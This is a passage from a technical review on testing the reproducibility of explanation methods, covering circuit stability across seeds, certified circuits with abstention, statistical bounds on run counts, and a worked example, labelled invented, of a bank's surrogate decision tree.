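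Circuits can also be quite reproducible. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), three discovery runs with different seeds and prompts gave circuits that generally overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), the circuits' edges varied more than the steering vectors built from them, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Circuits found from two samples of examples had an edge overlap of 0.77 on one task and 0.58 on another, but their steering vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97.

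Reproducibility also depends on whether circuits are compared by attention heads or by individual neurons. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) reports circuits from five seeds in ESM-3, a language model for proteins. Of the attention heads that appeared in any circuit, 83% appeared in at least four of the five, compared with 36% of the individual neurons. Chance overlap may explain part of this difference, since it is higher when a circuit includes a large share of the available components. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accounts for chance overlap by comparing discovered circuits with random circuits of the same size. In one model and one task, instability was 0.27 for the discovered circuits and 0.42 for the random ones.

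### Certified circuits and abstention

A method can abstain on borderline components instead of trying to classify every one correctly. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) builds a circuit from 1,000 runs of an existing discovery method. Each run uses a random subset of the dataset, made by deleting each example with probability p. A component is "in" if more than a fraction τ of the runs include it, and "out" if more than τ exclude it. Otherwise the method abstains, which also leaves the component out of the final circuit. For images, p is 0.6 and τ is 0.95.

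This rule comes with a mathematical guarantee. After r edits to the dataset, the share of runs that include a component can fall by at most 1 − pʳ, because a run that deletes all the edited examples is unaffected. A share above τ therefore stays above one half as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ. With the image settings, 1.5 − τ is 0.55, and pʳ is 0.6 for one edit and 0.36 for two, so the guarantee covers only one added, removed or replaced image.

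Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays unchanged, but they prove only that the majority decision on each certified component does. Suppose 96% of runs include a component, and replacing one image lowers this to 56%. Most runs would still include the component, but under the 95% rule the method would now abstain and leave it out of the circuit. Abstention therefore moves the cutoff for inclusion from 50% to 95%, and components near the new cutoff can still enter or leave the circuit.

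To test stability across seeds, Anani and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 40 times for each of 100 classes of photographs. The mean overlap between circuits was 0.973, and it was above 0.95 for every class. That mean is much higher than the 0.561 that Méloux and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. The 40 seeds changed only which images each run deleted, while the 50 photographs for each class stayed the same. Each decision was based on 1,000 runs, so most of that randomness averaged out. Without certification, the underlying method would return the same circuit every time from the same photographs, because it selects the highest-scoring components by a fixed rule.

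The result also comes from image classifiers. Anani and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-2, but there they compared the circuits' accuracy and size, not their overlap across seeds. For one GPT-2 task, they set p to 0.99 so that the guarantee covers 50 edits to a dataset of 100 prompts. At that setting, a run keeps only one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs would keep none.

Anani and colleagues also ran a more relevant test for images, checking whether new photographs give the same circuit. They repeated discovery on several collections with unusual backgrounds, image defects or hard-to-recognise objects. Certified circuits generally overlapped more with the originals than ordinary circuits did, although both varied widely on one collection. This is better evidence that abstention helps than the figure of 0.973.

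They also report that certified circuits are smaller and more accurate. On ordinary photographs, certified circuits with about a third of the network's components classified 95% of images correctly, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits. But the full network classified only 78% correctly, so the certified circuits must have labelled at least 17% of the images differently from the network. On photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the certified circuits scored 94% and the network 7%. The test for each class used only images of that class, so a circuit that labelled everything "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles, and high accuracy on this test is not evidence of fidelity to the network.

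Abstention makes the remaining claims more reliable but leaves fewer of them. A method that abstained on every component would be perfectly stable and explain nothing, like Turney's constant learner. With 50 images per class, the abstention rate rose towards 50% to 75% as Anani and colleagues required protection against more edits. With 500 images, it stayed below 30%, so more data can recover some of the lost claims.

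More data does not help when components are interchangeable. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, for example, units A and B are copies, and either could reproduce the behaviour alone. If each discovery run selects one of them at random, each appears in about half of the runs, so the method abstains on both and the resulting circuit cannot reproduce the behaviour. An accurate explanation would be "A or B". A user could find it by checking which undecided components appear in the same runs and which replace one another, but only if the method reports those components instead of omitting them.

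## How to test an explanation method for reproducibility

To test reproducibility, the tester first repeats the method with nothing changed, then changes one thing at a time, ending with a new network if the claim requires it. The unchanged runs come first because if two runs with the same seed already differ, the tester cannot attribute a difference between runs with new seeds to the seeds. In 2018, Guidotti and Ruggieri urged analysts to carry out a "stability impact assessment" alongside their usual accuracy checks, and noted that existing guidelines did not include one.

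### Fix the claim, then freeze everything else

The tester first writes down the claim that readers should be able to take from the surrogate, such as "the tree tests income first". This claim determines which measure to use. The tester then records the measure, the pass threshold and the number of runs before the first extraction. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, counted at least 15 measures of how consistently an algorithm selects features. They warn that, with so many available, researchers may be tempted to choose the one that makes their own algorithm look most stable.

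The choice of similarity measure can determine whether an explanation method appears reproducible. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) repeated explanations of a network that rates wine, using new seeds. Each explanation scored 11 features by how much they contributed to the network's uncertainty about one prediction. With LIME and SHAP, the cosine similarity between runs was about 0.95, but the rank correlation was between 0.005 and 0.13, so the order of the features was close to random. The two measures probably differed because both methods spread their scores almost evenly over the features. Two lists of nearly equal scores have a high cosine similarity whatever their order.

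Next, the tester saves the network's weights, the data, the software versions, the processor type, the batch size and every setting of the extraction procedure, including any seed that a library sets internally. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, lets other people confirm that they have the same weights. Even settings that look minor can affect whether the explanation is reproducible. Zhou, Xu and Hooker found that 10 candidate surrogates were enough for their method to return stable trees, but that stable formulas required at least 10,000.

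The record also has to define a run, which should include every step between the frozen network and the published surrogate. If an analyst searches ten times and keeps the best rule, as König and colleagues did with G-REX, then one run consists of all ten searches and the choice among them. Any pruning by hand is also part of the run. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which describes a system that builds readable models from DNA and RNA sequences, is a good example. Its stability test repeats the procedure that selected the reported model's features and records where the repetition differs from the original.

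### Repeat the extraction with the same seed

The tester restarts the program and reruns the extraction several times, preferably once on a different computer. A pass supports only the claim that a colleague with the same materials can regenerate the surrogate.

A failure means something is still uncontrolled. To help find it, the tester can compare the network's labels before comparing the surrogates. If the labels differ, the problem is in how the network runs; if they match but the trees differ, it is in the tree learner. Sometimes the tester can't remove the cause, for instance when a language model on another company's server writes the explanation. The report then has to state that every later result includes this extra variation.

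### Repeat it with new seeds and query samples

The tester gives each new run its own seed, from a list written in advance, and its own query sample from the same distribution, and keeps every run, even if the surrogate looks odd. If the procedure allows it, a second batch that reuses one saved query sample with new seeds shows how much of the variation comes from the search alone.

If a procedure can't generate new inputs, the tester can resample its fixed set of real ones. Méloux and colleagues did this by drawing 100 bootstrap datasets and repeating the whole circuit discovery on each. *SeqMaestro* instead randomly splits the data into two halves 50 times, which gives 100 fits. Results usually vary more on half-sized samples than on full-sized ones, so this design probably understates the stability of the original procedure. It also refits the model each time, so it tests learning from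 data rather than extraction from a frozen model.

If the runs agree, the tester can claim that another extraction from the same network, with the same query distribution and settings, would probably support the same statement. Agreement does not show that the statement is true of the network. If the runs disagree, no single surrogate can support the statement. The tester can then repeat the batch with ten times as many queries to help distinguish estimation error from ties.

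The settings deserve a similar check. Méloux and colleagues recommend varying them and disclosing it if a result appears only under one particular combination.

### Reorder the columns and hidden units

To reorder the input columns without changing the function, the tester adds code that restores the original order before the data reach the network. To reorder hidden units, the tester swaps two of them along with all their weights and biases. In a ReLU network, the tester can also double a unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights. This causes no rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic, so the output should stay the same to the last digit. In every case, the tester first confirms that the modified network gives the same labels on the saved inputs.

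If a procedure draws random values column by column, reordering the columns changes which values each column gets, so the same seed produces a different query sample. The tester can avoid this by saving one query sample and reordering its columns. If the procedure generates inputs as it builds the tree, as TREPAN does, the tester can instead compare a batch of runs in the original column order with a batch in random orders.

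A pass shows that the explanation stays the same across the layouts tried. Ten columns have 3,628,800 possible orders, so the tester can only sample them. A failure means that part of the explanation comes from the file's layout, not from the function. For example, if moving a column turns tree A into tree B, readers can still rely on the two thresholds but not on the order of the questions.

### Retrain only if the claim extends that far

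Testing a claim about what networks learn from a dataset requires training new networks, and ideally extracting several surrogates from each, as in the two-seed design. Neither study of stabilised surrogates did this. Zhou and colleagues state that they did not assess whether a different training sample would produce a different tree, and Zhou, Xu and Hooker warn that retraining on many bootstrap samples may take too much computation.

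If the surrogates agree across networks, the tester can extend the claim to other networks trained in the same way. If they disagree, they may be correctly reflecting differences between the networks, provided that surrogates of the same network agree well with each other. If surrogates of the same network do not agree well, the tester needs to examine the extraction procedure before interpreting the disagreement across networks.

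The sample size for a claim about networks is the number of independently trained networks. Extracting ten surrogates from each of ten such networks gives 100 surrogates, but the sample size is still ten.

### How many runs a test needs

Suppose the tester fixes a reference surrogate and then makes n fresh, independent runs. If each run has a chance p of not matching the reference, the chance that all n match is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

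p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n.

| Fresh runs, all matching | 95% upper bound on the chance of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten matching runs out of ten do not prove that a procedure is reproducible, because one that gives a different surrogate in one run out of four would produce that result about 6% of the time. The same limits apply to repeats with the same seed if the uncontrolled variation is random. Ten repeats would usually miss a fault that appears in 1% of runs.

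The bound assumes that the tester chose the reference before the fresh runs. If ten runs are identical and one of them serves as the reference, only nine are fresh, and the bound rises to 28%.

When some runs differ, the tester has to decide whether to report how often a run gives the most common surrogate or how often two runs match. For the depression-screening tree, the most common structure appeared in 86 of 100 runs, but only 74% to 76% of pairs of runs matched. One hundred runs form 4,950 pairs, and the 86 identical runs form 86 × 85 ÷ 2 = 3,655 matching pairs, or 74%. The other 14 runs add no matching pairs if they all differ from each other. If they are all the same, they add 91, which raises the share to 76%.

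### Intervals that count runs instead of pairs

The 4,950 pairs are not independent, because each run appears in 99 of them. The 74% therefore has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Treating the pairs as independent would give a margin of only about 1.2 points.

Resampling whole runs gives a suitable interval:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of runs once and save the scores.
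2. Draw as many runs as there were originally, at random and with repeats allowed.
3. Average the saved scores over the pairs in this new set, leaving out any pair made of two copies of the same run.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

This resampling needs no new extractions. Leaving out pairs of copies matters most in small tests, because two copies of the same run always match perfectly, and with ten runs about a tenth of the resampled pairs would be copies. If the tester has retrained the network, the resampling should draw whole networks, each with all its surrogates. The method fails when all runs are identical, because every resample then gives a perfect score and the interval has zero width. In that case, the tester should report the bound in the table above.

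Nogueira and colleagues give a formula for surrogates that one can describe by the features they use. For M runs and d available features, let p_f be the share of runs that use feature f, and let k be the average number of features per run. Then

v_f = [M ÷ (M − 1)] × p_f × (1 − p_f)

stability = 1 − (average of v_f over all d features) ÷ [(k/d) × (1 − k/d)]

The denominator is the variance expected from random selection, so random selection scores 0 on average and identical selections score 1. Their interval also treats each run as one observation, and they provide a test of whether the true stability exceeds a threshold chosen in advance.

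Suppose 20 trees each use four of ten features. All of them use the same three, while the fourth is income in 15 trees and debt in the other five. The average Dice score is 0.90, and the corrected stability is 0.84, with an interval from 0.76 to 0.91. On a scale that Nogueira and colleagues borrow from research on agreement between human raters, stability above 0.75 is excellent and below 0.40 is poor. But only 61% of pairs of these trees use the same four features, so an excellent rating on this general scale does not establish that the trees are reproducible enough for a particular reader.

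### What to report beside a stability score

Every stability score should be reported with the surrogate's fidelity and size, because simpler surrogates are easier to reproduce. Guidotti and Ruggieri found this pattern in models learned directly from data. On ten datasets, linear models were the most consistent in the features they used but ranked lowest in accuracy, and larger decision trees varied more in their number of nodes. Zhou, Xu and Hooker found the same problem in surrogates. On the breast-tissue data, their stabilisation method worked well with trees of up to three levels but no longer seemed to help when they allowed seven.

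A comparison between two methods is therefore fair only when their surrogates have similar sizes and fidelities, since a method can otherwise score better by returning a smaller tree. The report should give the lowest fidelity of any run as well as the average, because a reader may receive the worst surrogate.

The query distribution belongs there too. Zhou, Xu and Hooker got more stable three-level trees by drawing each feature independently than by drawing inputs close to the real data. They explain that independent draws explore more of the input space, which makes surrogates easier to tell apart, but the differences may lie in feature combinations that seldom occur in practice. A tester could therefore raise a stability score by using less realistic inputs.

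The remaining figure is a chance baseline. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares stability measures on all 16,384 pairs of subsets of seven features. The only measure without a correction for chance gave very different assessments from the others. For a single feature, the baseline in *SeqMaestro* is the average number of selected features divided by the number of candidates. If surrogates use 5 of 200 features, random choice would include each feature in 2.5% of runs, so a feature that appears in 30% of runs is far above chance, though still far from reproducible. If they use 8 of 10, the baseline is 80%, and appearing in 85% of runs is weak evidence that a feature matters. Shuffling the network's labels gives a stricter baseline for whole trees.

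### How to report an unstable explanation

If a method fails the test, the tester has many different surrogates and can present them in several ways. The simplest is to show the most common surrogate, with the percentage of runs that produced it and the percentage that produced the second most common. This suits someone who needs one working tool, such as a screening questionnaire. It is a poor choice when even the most common surrogate is rare, because readers tend to remember the tree and forget the percentage.

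Reporting the parts of an explanation that recur in nearly all runs often preserves more of it. Zhou, Xu and Hooker also applied the earlier split-by-split test to their mammography forest, and it returned one tree in 80 runs and another in 20, so only 68% of pairs of runs match. However, both trees split on irregular shape, a circumscribed margin and an age of 60 or over on every path, and they differ only in whether shape or margin comes first. The statement "the tree always uses these three splits" held in all 100 runs.

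The same test gave worse results on the breast-tissue forest, where the four most common structures had shares of only 14%, 12%, 10% and 7%. But all four have the same question at the top and the same two questions on the next level, and differ only on the bottom level. Counting how often those three questions recurred across all 100 runs might well have produced a finding worth reporting.

This approach requires a cut-off for "nearly all". In stability selection, a statistical method that keeps the features chosen most often across subsamples, the usual recommendation is a cut-off between 60% and 90%. However, *Integrated path stability selection* (2024) notes that the results are sensitive to the cut-off even within that range. Reporting the frequencies is safer, because readers can then apply their own cut-off.

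Recurring parts may also make a poor surrogate when combined. Three rules that each appear in 90% of runs may appear together in as few as 70%. Keeping only frequent rules can also lower accuracy, as Liu and Mazumder show with rule sets learned from five splits of an astronomical dataset. SIRUS, which keeps the most frequent rules, recovered two of its nine rules in every split and had an R² of 0.74. RuleFit, which selects rules only for accuracy, recovered none and reached 0.85. MOSS, which selects rules for both frequency and accuracy, recovered four and reached 0.83. The loss is therefore partly avoidable, but the tester has to measure fidelity again after discarding the less frequent parts.

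Reporting the full set of surrogates, with a count for each, is the best choice when a rare result matters, for instance when an auditor wants to know whether any extraction relies on a sensitive feature. If a surrogate occurs in 3% of extractions, one hundred runs have a 95% chance of producing it at least once. The full set can be long, but the tester can shorten it by merging trees that compute the same function and showing one example from each group of similar trees.

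For most readers, the recurring parts with their frequencies seem the best main result, with the full counts in an appendix.

### A worked decision

Suppose a bank wants to publish a decision tree with seven questions as an explanation of its loan network. Before the fresh runs, an analyst extracts a reference tree and writes down two claims. The stronger claim is that the procedure returns this exact structure, ignoring small differences in thresholds. The weaker claim is that the top three questions concern only income and debt.

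Each claim passes if at most four of 100 fresh runs produce a mismatch, which shows with 95% confidence that the chance of a mismatch is below 10%. The limit is four because, if the true chance were exactly 10%, four or fewer mismatches would occur in 2.4% of such tests, and five or fewer in 5.8%. The analyst can test both claims at this limit and still keep the risk of any false pass below 5%, since the two risks add up to at most 4.8%.

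A procedure with a true mismatch rate of 5% would fail this standard more than half the time, because 100 runs are too few to show that it is good enough. For a single claim, 300 runs would allow up to 21 mismatches, and the same procedure would pass about 95% of the time.

The analyst also requires at least 90% fidelity in every run, and the weaker claim must hold in fewer than 20 of 100 extractions from shuffled labels. Every fresh run uses a new random column order, so that the same batch also covers column order. The invented results are as follows.

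| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Explained model | One loan network, with weights and checksum saved |
| Query sample | 20,000 new inputs per run, from a distribution fitted to the training data |
| Surrogate size | Seven questions on three levels |
| Same seed | 5 of 5 repeats identical, on two computers |
| Fresh runs | 100, with seeds listed in advance and none dropped |
| Fidelity | Average 93%, lowest 91% |
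| Exact structure | 88 of 100 match; upper bound on a mismatch 19% |
| Pairs with the same structure | 78%; interval 67% to 88% |
| Only income and debt in the top three questions | 98 of 100; upper bound on a mismatch 6% |
| The same statement with shuffled labels | 4 of 100 |
| Retrained networks | Not tested |

The exact structure fails, with 12 mismatches against a limit of four. The weaker claim passes, with two mismatches, adequate fidelity and a frequency far above the baseline. The bank can therefore state that extracted trees of this size consistently put income and debt at the top for this network. It should not present the complete tree as the only explanation or extend the statement to next year's retrained network. If the analyst had chosen a limit of 20% after seeing the results, the complete tree would have passed too.
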